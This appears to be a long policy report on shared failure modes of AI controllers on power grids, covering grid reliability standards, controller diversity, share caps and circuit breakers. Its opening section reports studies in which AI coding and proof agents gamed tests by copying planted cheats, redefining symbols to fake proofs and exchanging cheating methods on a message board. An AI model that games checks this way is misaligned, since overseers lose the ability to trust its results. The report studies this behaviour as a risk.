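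Copying does not explain all of this. Only six agents could see the planted cheater at first, but 11% of the 191 is about 21 agents, so most of them could not have copied it. A separate experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail also leads agents to cheat. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. The experiments that changed only the record's contents are therefore better evidence of copying than the gap between 44% and 2%.

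Cheating also depended on the programming problem. About a third of the network tests used a second problem, and no agent cheated on it. Models differed too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted one. In an informal reply to the study, *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's coding agent on it 200 times. The agent never copied the cheat, but never removed it either. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

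Cheating has also spread without a planted example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents writing mathematical proofs. One discovered how to make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones.

### How contagion differs from a shared flaw

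When controllers share a flaw, each has it before they interact. Any one of them would fail alone if it received the input that exposes the flaw. All of them can fail in the same second, and cutting communications between them would not help.

In contagion, an agent that usually behaves well alone changes its behavior after it sees what another agent has done. Vaid's agents had fixed models, and their instructions always forbade cheating. Tests of single agents would have found a cheating rate of 7% and missed the 94%. But contagion needs a channel, such as a shared record, and takes time to spread through a network. Operators may be able to stop it by removing bad examples or closing the channel, but neither step would fix a flaw that the agents share.

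Contagion can be worse when all the agents in a network run the same model, because the copies are likely to be equally susceptible. If some agents behaved as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's tests, they would not pass the cheat on, so a mix of models would limit the spread even if it did not prevent the first case.

After an incident, it is difficult to tell whether agents influenced each other or already shared a tendency. In 2026, OpenAI agents used a message board to exchange ways of cheating on a task. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents would have been unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may have encouraged a tendency that the agents already shared.

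Nobody has shown this kind of contagion among grid controllers. Battery software does not normally read other companies' code or decisions, but language model agents in a control room might read one another's maintenance tickets. If one agent silenced an overload alarm by raising its limit, and the ticketing system marked the problem as solved, other agents searching for solved problems could copy the method on other lines. A software update that mistakenly raised every limit would have the same physical effect, but all at once.

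### Scenario studies

Some researchers have tried to identify dangerous interactions by reasoning through scenarios. These studies don't measure how likely the scenarios are, but they can help researchers decide what to simulate.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes four patterns that AI agents might produce in a smart grid. Trading agents could herd and make prices swing, or learn to keep prices high without an agreement. Agents could also develop ways of communicating that nobody designed. Agents of different kinds could interact chaotically, so a varied fleet may not be stable.

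In *Organising AI for safety* (2025), Gazos, Kahn and colleagues, from research institutions in Karlsruhe and Bamberg, examined proposals for AI control of microgrids, small local grids that can disconnect from the main grid and run alone. They relied on published designs because most such controllers were still at the research stage. For each design, they asked:

- whether engineers can trace how its parts affect one another
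- how tightly those parts are coupled
- whether control is central or spread out
- how quickly the system changes
- how well its controllers can adapt

Their argument partly counters the usual worry about automation. An adaptive controller could loosen the tight coupling that Charles Perrow considered dangerous, by absorbing a disturbance that a fixed rule would pass on. But it can adapt only within the limits of its training data, whereas human operators can improvise when something entirely new happens. It also makes the interactions between parts more complex.

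Both studies are mainly about how AI systems interact with each other or with equipment. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) also includes the operator. In its scenario, a transmission company uses an AI assistant that draws on manuals, incident tickets and notes about the grid. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, and during an emergency the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. A tired operator accepts the recommendation, which puts more stress on neighbouring systems. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information, which delays the recovery. A model that contained only power lines and generators would miss this reuse, because the tools may have no physical connection.

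## What grid reliability standards require operators to survive

Anyone who simulates a grid has to choose which disturbances to try. Power engineers have recorded their choices in reliability standards, which list the failures a grid must be able to survive. Each list contains the failures that engineers judged credible enough to justify the cost of preparing for them. A failure may be missing because engineers thought it too unlikely, or because it had never happened when they wrote the list.

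NERC standard TPL-001-5.1, *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, contains the main North American list of failures to plan for. It took effect in July 2023 and applies to the organisations that plan the transmission grid. Every year they must assess their part of the grid by simulating these failures under high and low demand.

### Failures that must not cause a cascade

The standard sorts these failures into categories P0 to P7. The last column below shows whether a plan may rely on cutting off customers who weren't supplied through the failed equipment.

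| Category | What fails | Example | May the plan cut off other customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing | A hot afternoon with all equipment working | No |
| P1 | One element | A large generator trips | No, with narrow exceptions |
| P2 | One element, usually inside a substation | A short circuit on a busbar, the conductor that joins several lines | In some cases |
| P3 | A generator, then another element after operators have adjusted the grid | A power station fails in the morning and a line in the afternoon | No, with narrow exceptions |
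| P4 | A short circuit, and a line breaker that sticks | Lightning strikes a line and the breaker at one end stays closed | Mostly only at 300 kV or below |
| P5 | A short circuit, and a protection component without a backup | A transformer's only relay does not respond to a fault | Only at 300 kV or below |
| P6 | Two elements other than generators, with time to adjust in between | A line fails, and later a transformer | Yes |
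| P7 | Two circuits on the same towers, or both halves of a direct-current line | A tower collapses | Yes |

One rule covers every category: "Cascading and uncontrolled islanding shall not occur." Islanding means part of the grid separates from the rest. If a simulation shows a violation, the planner must produce a plan to correct it, for example by building a line, changing the protection or arranging for some generators to disconnect automatically.

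The time to adjust between failures in P3 and P6 can prevent an overload. In the earlier example of three 500 MW lines supplying a city, two lines carry 450 MW each after the first fails. Operators can then start power stations in the city until the two lines carry 500 MW in total, so that either could carry the full amount if the other failed. If the second line fails before operators can act, the last one has to carry 900 MW, 80% more than its limit.

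The standard classifies that faster sequence as an extreme event, along with events such as the loss of a whole substation, a major gas pipeline or every line in a shared corridor. Planners must study the extreme events they expect to be most severe, but the grid doesn't have to survive them. If a simulated extreme event causes a cascade, planners must evaluate ways to make the event less likely or less harmful, but they don't have to carry any of them out.

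Two of the extreme events resemble a failure of many similar controllers. One is "a successful cyber attack", and the other is a shutdown of nuclear plants, for a day or more, from "common causes such as problems with similarly designed plants". France had a shutdown of this kind in late 2021, when the utility EDF found cracks in pipes at one reactor and took all four reactors of that design out of service, about 6,000 MW in total. EDF could choose when to shut down the reactors that were still running, so the grid did not lose all that capacity at once.

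Both events are listed only for steady-state studies, which calculate how power flows after the grid has settled. The separate list for stability studies, which follow the first seconds after a failure, includes neither. A planner could therefore study a cyberattack by removing several power stations from a model and recalculating the flows, without simulating the first seconds, when a mass disconnection causes most of its damage.

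### Where a shared software error would fall

Each event in P1 to P7 involves one or two failures at known places, not many controllers acting wrongly at the same moment. A planner worried about a faulty software update could study it as an extreme event, because both lists of extreme events end with an open entry for other events that could, based on experience, disturb a wide area. But few planners have experience of such an update, and the standard would not require them to fix what they found.

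P5 is the closest planning event because it covers a hidden weakness in the protection system. It applies to relays, communication links, battery supplies and control circuits that have no backup. A relay counts as backed up if an alternative can clear a fault about as quickly. The backup does not have to run different software, so two identical relays satisfy the standard even if one flaw would disable both.

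The standard also exempts some components without a backup if a control centre monitors them, presumably because staff would notice a breakdown and repair it. But a software flaw may give no warning until an input exposes it. P5 covers only protection that fails to act, but the relay on Ohio's Sammis–Star line in 2003 and the wind farm software in South Australia in 2016 acted as designed.

Planners must also simulate how automatic controls would respond to each failure. This includes every disconnection expected from protection and other controls, and the operation of devices that regulate voltage or power flow. The rule could cover a large fleet of AI controllers, but planners can include only behaviour that someone has disclosed, and nobody had disclosed the wind farms' limit in South Australia.

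Some details of the rule reflect older failures. It specifically mentions generators that disconnect when voltage is too low, but not those that disconnect when it is too high, as happened in Spain. Stability studies must include automatic reclosing that takes less than one second, but in Virginia in 2024, the reclosing that led data centres to disconnect came about 16 seconds after the fault.

Planners may reuse a study for up to five years, or longer with a technical justification, if the grid has not materially changed. The standard does not specify whether a software update counts as a material change. A vendor that updates its controllers monthly could release 60 versions in five years.

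The standard changes slowly. NERC's board adopted the current version in November 2018, and it took effect more than four and a half years later. A pending revision would cover inverters better. It follows a 2023 order from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator that approves NERC's standards. The order, *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources* (2023), directed NERC to fill gaps in areas including planning studies.

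FERC has explained that solar plants and other inverter-based equipment show "common mode failures" that become more serious when many devices act together. The concern about AI controllers is very similar. The revised planning standard, TPL-001-6, passed its final industry ballot on 23 July 2026, according to Texas RE, which monitors compliance with NERC's standards in Texas. NERC's *Project 2025-04 Order No. 901 Planning Studies* gives 4 November as the deadline for filing it with FERC.

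Security rules have also begun to address the combined risk from many small systems. In March 2026 FERC (2026) approved CIP-003-11, a standard meant to prevent a coordinated attack through many control systems that each have a low impact alone. It adds controls to authenticate remote users, protect login information in transit and detect malicious communications. A vendor's faulty update could pass all these checks, because it would come from an authorised user and contain nothing malicious.

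### How large a sudden loss grids prepare for

Operators also need to know how many megawatts they could lose at once, since this determines how much fast reserve they hold. A grid may cope better with losing generation than with losing demand, or the reverse, so the table lists the two separately.

| Grid | Lost generation | Lost demand |
|---|---|---|
| Continental Europe | 3,000 MW | 3,000 MW |
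| Great Britain | Up to 1,800 MW | About 1,400 MW, if one of the largest undersea cables fails while exporting |
| Texas | 2,750 MW | About 2,600 MW |
| Eastern Interconnection | About 3,200 MW | No matching figure |

The European figures come from an EU regulation on system operation, and the British generation figure comes from Britain's security standard. The American generation figures come from BAL-003, NERC's frequency response standard, which NERC reviews every year. The Texas figure for lost demand is ERCOT's estimate of what its grid could tolerate. The Eastern Interconnection is the large grid that includes PJM.

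These figures are the losses operators prepare for, but a grid can sometimes survive more, as the Eastern Interconnection did in July 2026. A grid can also fail to cope with a smaller loss, because operators often hold only enough reserve for the largest single loss possible at that moment.

On 9 August 2019, Britain's grid operator was holding about 1,000 MW of reserve, to match the largest single loss it expected that day. Each small generator on the grid was far too small to affect that figure. After lightning struck a transmission line, a large offshore wind farm and a gas-fired power station lost output almost together. About 500 MW of small generators also disconnected, because the disturbance wrongly triggered protection meant to shut them down when they are separated from the grid. The total loss soon reached nearly 1,900 MW, and automatic load shedding cut off about 1.1 million customers.

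### How much equipment one vendor supplies

The largest inverter manufacturers each supply far more capacity than any grid could withstand losing at once. In a 2025 report for the trade association SolarPower Europe, the consultancy DNV found that more than a dozen manufacturers each had well over 3,000 MW of inverters in Europe. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, whose members compete with Chinese suppliers, says Chinese companies made the inverters for more than 200,000 MW of Europe's solar capacity. According to the research firm Wood Mackenzie, the Chinese companies Huawei and Sungrow together shipped 55% of the world's inverter capacity in 2024.

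Home batteries are also becoming a large fleet. In 2025 Tesla announced that it had installed a million Powerwalls worldwide. At 5 kW each, the continuous output of an older model, they could together deliver about 5,000 MW, although no single grid has all of them.

Installed capacity overstates what a grid could lose. A better estimate is

sudden loss = installed capacity × share of capacity in use × share that disconnects

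If one vendor has 10,000 MW of solar inverters in continental Europe, running at half capacity at noon, and 60% of their output disconnects, the grid loses 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3,000 MW. That is the full loss the European grid prepares for, and 60% is roughly the share of data centre load that left the grid in Virginia in July 2026. At midnight the same flaw would cause no loss, because solar panels produce no power then. Batteries could fail at any hour, and a battery that switches from full discharge to full charge changes the balance between supply and demand by twice its capacity.

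Market share is only a rough guide to shared behaviour. One company's inverters may run many versions of its software, and some have no internet connection that could deliver a faulty update. At large solar plants, a separate controller from another company often decides what the inverters do. But two brands may use the same forecast or trading software.

No public register appears to record how many megawatts each software version controls on each grid, let alone how many each learned policy controls. A grid operator would need that figure to compare a software failure with the losses in the table, or to enforce a limit on any policy's share.

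### New rules for data centres

The response to the events in Virginia shows how a new failure enters the standards. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). An earlier alert had revealed that utilities and grid operators generally lacked adequate procedures for computing loads. NERC called on them to take seven actions:

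1. Collect detailed models of data centres, including the settings of their backup power and the conditions in which they disconnect and reconnect.
2. Study how much computing load each area can accept, and identify credible failures in which the combined loss of many sites would break planning limits.
3. Review the studies when a site grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use.
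4. Test new sites before they begin normal operation, if possible at 10% above and below normal voltage.
5. Correct weaknesses on the grid side, and work with customers so that their sites stay connected through ordinary faults.
6. Install recorders that capture what each site does during a disturbance.
7. Set up direct communication with data centres, and give them instructions when needed to prevent an emergency.

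The instruction to study combined losses is the most relevant to AI controllers, because it means operators must plan for the sudden loss of many separate sites. The instruction about changed settings would also help with software, since a new setting can change how a site behaves without any new equipment.

Under the fifth action, NERC wants utilities to make sure that ordinary faults do not interrupt the supply to data centres, but this does not cover load that customers disconnect themselves, which is what happened in Virginia. For that problem, the alert only tells utilities to coordinate improvements with their customers "where possible".

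The alert required its recipients only to acknowledge it by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August. NERC could not penalise them if they took none of the seven actions. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that the alert addressed companies already registered with NERC that deal with computing loads. Data centres themselves were not yet in a registration category.

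On 16 July FERC ordered NERC to write binding rules for data centres and other computational loads. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) supported NERC's existing plans but called for "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". It gave NERC until 31 December to file a first set of standards and the criteria for registering data centres, and until 1 March 2027 to file a plan for the next set. The order came six days before the largest disconnection in Virginia. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026) notes that the order bound NERC and did not itself set requirements for data centres.

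NERC (2026) drafted three new standards and opened them for comment until 18 September. CLO-001 covers connection, studies and modelling data, CLO-002 covers operating data and communications, and CLO-003 covers protection and the recording of disturbances. In an August presentation to a Texas working group, NERC (2026) said this first set leaves out technical specifics.

NERC also narrowed the group of sites it would register. Between May and August, it raised its proposed thresholds from 20 MW to 50 MW for load and from 60 kV to 100 kV for connection voltage. Higher thresholds spare smaller companies the cost of compliance, but small sites that share a setting can disconnect together and add up to a large loss. In the July 2024 event, the average loss was only about 25 MW per connection point. Some of those points may belong to larger sites, so the loss figures alone do not show how much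 load would be exempt.

The standards passed their final ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*) but still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, Patel later reported.

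In July, the Texas Public Utility Commission voted unanimously for rules meant to prevent cascading outages (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). The Texas ride-through rule, NOGRR282, specifies the voltage and frequency disturbances during which large computing loads must be able to stay connected. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* reports that a draft NERC white paper recommends NOGRR282 as a baseline for requirements across NERC's territory.

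PJM's proposal, filed on 16 November, would set ride-through requirements for computing loads of 50 MW or more from 16 January 2027. New sites would have to comply before they could connect and operate, while existing sites would have a year to comply. PJM says the requirements would have reduced the effects of the July 2026 event if data centres had been following them. It plans to develop limits later on how quickly these loads can change their consumption.

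In early December 2026, the Texas rule was the only one of these measures that required data centres to ride through disturbances. However, some utilities, including Dominion, set their own conditions for new customers. The NERC and PJM proposals depended on FERC, and the seven actions remained voluntary.

The response to the data centre problem has been much quicker than the response to the solar inverter problem. The Blue Cut fire exposed the inverter problem in August 2016, and FERC (2025) approved a ride-through standard for inverter-based generators in July 2025, almost nine years later. NERC filed its data centre standards about 28 months after the July 2024 event. Even 28 months is slow compared with software changes, which a vendor can make across a whole fleet in a day.

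Ride-through rules work well for AI controllers because they specify what a site must do at its connection to the grid, whatever software it runs. A learned policy would have to meet the same limits as a fixed threshold. But the rules do not limit how strongly a fleet of batteries reacts to a price, and a learned policy that passes a test of the listed disturbances could still fail during one outside the list.

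### Rules written for AI

The texts that address AI in critical infrastructure mostly cover one system at a time. NERC's non-binding 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations treats AI mainly as a tool to support operators.

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, including those of Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, published guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning the computers and devices that control physical equipment. They advise operators to understand AI's risks, use it only where the benefit justifies those risks, test and govern it, and keep human oversight and a safe way to operate if it fails. They also recommend asking vendors how their products use AI and warn against letting language models make safety decisions.

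This guidance is voluntary. An operator that followed all of it would know more about its own controllers, but not how many other companies had bought the same ones. Even a safe fallback could make many controllers fail together. If every battery controller stopped when it received doubtful data, a faulty weather feed could stop the whole fleet.

The European Union has gone further by passing a law, the AI Act, which classes AI as high-risk when companies intend to use it as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers must manage the risks of these systems, use suitable training data, keep automatic logs, allow human oversight, and make the systems accurate and robust. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them for this category until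 2 December 2027.

Many grid controllers are hard to classify under the term "safety component." An AI system that protects a substation from overload would probably count, but a program that bids a battery into the market probably would not, because its purpose is to earn money. Thousands of copies of that program could still disturb the grid more than one failed substation.

The Act also requires an assessment of each high-risk system before it goes on sale, but sets no limit on how much of a grid one system may control. Providers must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it. After a disruption, a regulator might notice from these reports that one product had failed at several companies, which could help to reveal a shared flaw.

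## Requirements for diversity among controllers

A diversity requirement makes some controllers differ from others so that a single flaw cannot affect them all. Nuclear regulators and aircraft makers have long used such requirements, mainly to keep a backup from failing along with the system it backs up. On a grid, each controller operates its own equipment, so diversity could limit the size of the disturbance when one policy fails but could not prevent it.

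### What can differ

Controllers can differ in at least seven ways. These differences help prevent shared errors much more than they help prevent the other two causes of large failures.

| What differs | Shared errors | Reasonable actions that add up | One failure causing the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Helps if one vendor's data include a disturbance that another's lack | Little effect | Little effect |
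| Base model | Helps against flaws that every product built on one model inherits | Little effect | Little effect |
| Algorithm | Helps against some flaws, but not against missing data | Helps only if the controllers act at different times or respond less in total | Little effect |
| Vendor | Helps against a faulty update or a security breach at one company | Little effect | Little effect |
| Sensors and data feeds | Helps against a false reading or forecast | Helps if controllers no longer follow one common signal | Little effect |
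| Settings | Helps against one badly chosen limit | Helps if it spreads the responses out | Depends on whether each action eases the disturbance |
| Update time | Helps if a bad update shows itself before every site has it | Little effect | Little effect |

An overloaded line shifts its power onto neighbouring lines regardless of what software is running nearby, so diversity among controllers affects a cascade mostly by making the first failure smaller.

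Varied settings can slow a cascade when each response weakens the signal that triggers it. German engineers gave older solar inverters different cut-off frequencies. Each group that switched off would lower the grid's frequency, which might then never reach the next group's limit. Relays in Spain also had different voltage limits, but these did not stop the cascade because each disconnection raised the voltage and brought it closer to the next limit.

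The number of vendors is a poor measure of diversity. In *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, a 1994 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Preckshot ranked differences between systems by how much they contribute to diversity. He ranked two fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer above one design from two manufacturers. In extreme cases, two suppliers sell the same circuit board under different labels. For software, he ranked differences in algorithms and program structure highest and differences in programming language lowest. The recent experiment in which AI-written programs made the same geometric mistake in three languages fits that ranking.

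### A backup with the same flaw

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the British air traffic control company NATS could no longer process flight plans automatically. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to the plan for one flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

A flight plan lists named positions along the route, called waypoints. Eurocontrol, the European body that distributes the plans, had added extra waypoints to this one. NATS's program then had to work out where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace. It found the entry point but rejected the first two candidates for the exit because neither was in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in France, code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

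The program calculated that the flight left UK airspace before entering it. It treated the flight plan as corrupt and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep false data from reaching air traffic controllers. The backup took over immediately, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the program typically handled 800 in a busy hour. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

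The main system and the backup had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but ran the same software on the same hardware, so the backup protected NATS against a broken machine but not a flawed program. The program had processed more than 15 million flight plans without revealing the flaw, because none had contained this combination of waypoints.

A separately written backup would probably have helped. NATS had specified that the program must cope with duplicate waypoint codes, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, left out the necessary logic because the coding was more complex than it had expected. Another company might have included the logic, or it might have gone wrong at the same difficult point, as some programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did despite working separately.

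A cheaper design change could also have kept the backup running, by preventing it from receiving a plan that had just shut down the main system. Frequentis Comsoft agreed in hindsight that the design should have done this. NATS defended the shutdown, arguing that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many.

Manual entry was a truly different backup, but it had less than a tenth of the capacity. NATS estimated that raising this to 80% would take about 200 more staff and cost £10.75 million a year. The spending would break even only if a failure as costly as the one in 2023 happened about every seven to nine years. The reviewers accepted that the expense was not justified, and NATS also argued that so much manual entry would introduce more errors.

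NATS already uses diverse software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. It told the reviewers that the cost of development, integration and safety checks was the main obstacle to wider use. The reviewers recommended that NATS reconsider its policy on software diversity. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) lists that recommendation as complete but does not state whether NATS changed any software.

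### US nuclear rules

US regulations require designers of reactor protection systems to use techniques such as diversity "to the extent practical". In Preckshot's method for checking a design, the analyst first divides it into blocks, such as individual computers, whose internal failures should not spread to other equipment. The analyst then decides which blocks are too similar to count as diverse, assumes that those blocks fail together, and calculates whether the remaining equipment could keep radiation within set limits during each accident in the plant's safety analysis.

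This method does not require predicting how the software will fail. Preckshot considered listing every possible software error both impossible and unnecessary. A grid operator could use the same approach with learned policies by assuming that every copy fails and calculating what happens to the grid.

In 1993 the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that if a common-cause failure could disable a safety function, the plant must have a diverse means of performing that function or a suitable substitute. They relaxed this policy in 2023. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the NRC's guidance for staff who review applications, explains that a diverse means is now mandatory only if the failure poses a significant risk and the applicant cannot show that other measures are adequate. One such measure is an independent timer that puts equipment into a safe state if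 the software stops working properly. An operator who can act in time counts as a diverse means.

Applicants can also avoid the need for diversity by testing, but the tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. A simple device might be tested this fully, but a learned policy that reads dozens of continuously changing measurements could not be, so under this standard it would need a diverse backup or another safeguard.

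The guidance also bars diverse parts of a system from sharing power supplies, memory or communications modules if a fault in one of these could disable the safety function. They must not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. Two battery controllers from different vendors would probably not meet these requirements if both depended on one cloud service for their updates. Reviewers must also consider software that acts when it should not, whereas the closest category in the North American grid planning standard covers only protection that fails to act.

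It is still hard to say how much diversity is enough. The NRC has published a method for scoring diversity but warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that applicants should not rely on it alone.

The rules may soon become more flexible. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed an explicit requirement to address common-cause failures in safety systems, but would let applicants choose measures other than diversity. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a broader July 2026 proposal that would let applicants justify departures from the general design criteria, including the diversity provision, without requesting separate exemptions.

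### Unlike computers at Airbus

The Airbus A320, certified in 1988, has five main flight control computers of two types. Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001) explain in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* that Thomson-CSF made two, while SFENA and Aerospatiale made the other three. The two types have different processors, internal designs and functional specifications.

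Each computer also has two channels, one that controls the aircraft and one that monitors the first, and each channel has its own software. The A320 therefore carries four software packages, although one could be enough. The designers accepted the extra development cost because a flaw common to all five computers could disable the whole electrical control system. Pilots can still fly safely with one working computer, and the rudder and horizontal stabiliser have a mechanical backup.

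When the two channels in a computer disagree by more than a set threshold for long enough, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. The designers had to set the threshold high enough that slight differences in sensors and timing between channels would not disconnect healthy computers, but low enough to catch dangerous errors. Anyone who uses one AI controller to check a different one would face the same choice, though the harmless disagreements would probably be larger.

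In conference slides, Airbus (2004) presents dissimilar computers as a defence against design and manufacturing errors, used alongside strict development standards.

Diversity among controllers is easier to ensure on an aircraft than on a grid because one company chooses all the aircraft's computers and tests them together. Battery owners on a grid buy their controllers separately, so without a rule nobody is responsible for making sure the controllers differ.

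### A limit on one policy's share

The simplest such rule would cap the share of a fleet that any one policy may control. Suppose a grid can absorb a sudden change of 3,000 MW, the amount for which continental Europe prepares, and has 12,000 MW of batteries. Since a battery that reverses from full charging to full discharging counts twice,

maximum share = largest change the grid can absorb / (2 × total battery capacity)
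= 3,000 / (2 × 12,000) = 12.5%

No policy may then run more than 1,500 MW of batteries, and the fleet needs at least eight policies.

Eight policies are enough only if they have equal shares and the whole reserve is available. If a storm has just disconnected 1,000 MW of demand, the grid can absorb only 2,000 MW more in the same direction, so the maximum share falls to 8.3% and the fleet needs 12 policies. If the fleet doubles in size, the original 12.5% limit falls to 6.25%. A regulator could avoid revising the percentage by setting the limit in megawatts.

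These figures assume the worst case, in which every battery under one policy reverses at once. If no more than half of a policy's batteries could ever reverse at once, four policies would be enough. A regulator would need strong evidence for that limit before relying on it.

The limit fails if the eight policies share something that can make them all act wrongly:

| What the eight policies share | Largest change if the shared part fails |
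|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,000 MW |
| One base model behind five policies, another behind three | 15,000 MW |
| One price or weather feed behind all eight | 24,000 MW |

To be reliable, the 1,500 MW limit would therefore have to apply to every base model, data feed and update service as well as every policy. This would be hard to achieve because few companies develop large base models and a market may publish only one price. A regulator would have to limit how controllers respond to any signal they must all use.

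Training controllers on separate data can help, but only if there is enough data for each controller. Cohen and colleagues show that when models train on separate, full-size samples, the probability that they all fail on a particular input shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. For example, if each model has a 10% chance of failing on an input, three models have a 0.1% chance of all failing on it.

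Recordings of rare disturbances are scarce, however, and vendors might have to divide the ones that exist. In the earlier example, where one disturbance in 1,000 involves a rapid series of voltage dips, 5,000 shared recordings leave a 0.7% chance that no vendor has an example. If eight vendors divide those recordings equally, each gets 625, and the chance that a particular vendor has no example is

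0.999^625 = 54%

On average, about four of the eight policies would then have no example to learn from. The chance that all eight lack one is still 0.7%. Dividing the data would do little harm in a system that needs only one good policy, but on this grid four bad policies could cause a 12,000 MW change.

### The case against diversity

More policies mean more software to test and secure. Testers need about 1,500 trials of a policy to have a 95% chance of finding a flaw that appears in one trial out of 500. If they split those trials evenly among eight policies, their chance of finding such a flaw in any particular policy falls to 31%. Each policy would also spend less time in operation, so rare faults would take longer to appear.

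A regulator could require the full number of trials for every policy, at eight times the cost. Sharing one simulator would save money, but if the simulator left out repeated voltage dips, all eight policies could pass with the same weakness.

Eight policies also have more chances to fail than one. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of a failure that reverses all its batteries, and these failures are independent:

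| | One policy | Eight equal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 1% | 7.7% |
| Change in power from each failure | 24,000 MW | 3,000 MW |
| Average change per year | 240 MW | 240 MW |

Diversity is worthwhile here because the grid can survive a change of 3,000 MW but not one of 24,000 MW. But if the grid could actually absorb only 2,000 MW, any of these failures might cause a blackout, and having eight policies instead of one would make a blackout almost eight times as likely. A regulator who overestimated the reserve could therefore do harm by requiring diversity. Security involves a similar trade-off, since attackers would have eight companies to choose from, but breaking into one would let them control less equipment.

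Coordination is harder with many manufacturers. One manufacturer can correct a common setting across thousands of sites, but several might interpret the same request differently. Rules for behaviour at the grid connection, such as ride-through rules, reduce this problem, but a common requirement can also be dangerous, as Germany's 50.2 Hz rule was.

Mixed fleets may also interact unexpectedly, as Darius and colleagues warned. One vendor can train its controllers together to share the work of correcting a surplus, while controllers from separate vendors may all respond or all wait. But for the same total response, identical controllers overshoot just as badly as different ones. No published experiment appears to have compared the two kinds of fleet on a realistic grid, so this objection is a good reason to test mixed fleets but only weakly supports a monoculture.

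The objection that diversity may lower quality is harder to answer. Preckshot warned that an inexperienced organisation may guarantee diversity but make basic mistakes that a better one would avoid. A cap of 12.5% could force many owners to buy a less accurate controller, and Gorbett and colleagues found that lower accuracy can cancel much of the benefit of switching to a different model family. A cap therefore needs a minimum quality standard for every policy. If a grid has only three good products, limiting how fast they can act might make it safer than adding five more vendors would.

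### Proposals for AI

Concern about AI monocultures is much more common than detailed proposals for preventing them. In *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey warned that widespread use of deep learning could make the financial system more fragile and that existing rules would probably be inadequate. Gensler later chaired the SEC, which did not adopt a rule requiring diversity among AI models.

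*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists "monoculture collapse" among six ways groups of language model agents can fail. The paper, which the Australian government supported, helps organisations analyse such risks but leaves the choice of remedies to them. It covers agents under one organisation's control, whereas a grid has many owners.

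No regulator appears to have limited the share of a power grid that one AI policy or base model may control. The nuclear rules come closest, but they apply only within a single plant. To set a limit, a regulator would first have to find out which products share components, and the companies that use them may not know. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that suppliers often keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and argue that regulation should cover the whole AI supply chain. For a limit on grid share, this would mean requiring vendors to disclose the base models, data feeds and update services behind each controller.

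## Circuit breakers, rate limits and staged changes

A limit on one policy's share of a grid works only if regulators know which products share components. A circuit breaker, in the stock exchange sense, doesn't require that knowledge because it automatically stops or restricts what traders or controllers may do once a measurement passes a threshold, whatever software they run. Other safeguards slow every change or let a simpler rule or a person take over.

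| Mechanism | Trigger | Action | Speed | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load shedding | Frequency falls to a set level | Cuts off a block of customers | About a quarter of a second | Operators reconnect customers gradually |
| Islanding | Loss of major links, or very low frequency | Separates one part of the grid from another | About a second | Operators match the two parts' frequency and voltage, then rejoin them |
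| Trading halt | A price moves too far | Stops trading | Immediate, or after some seconds | An auction sets a new price minutes later |
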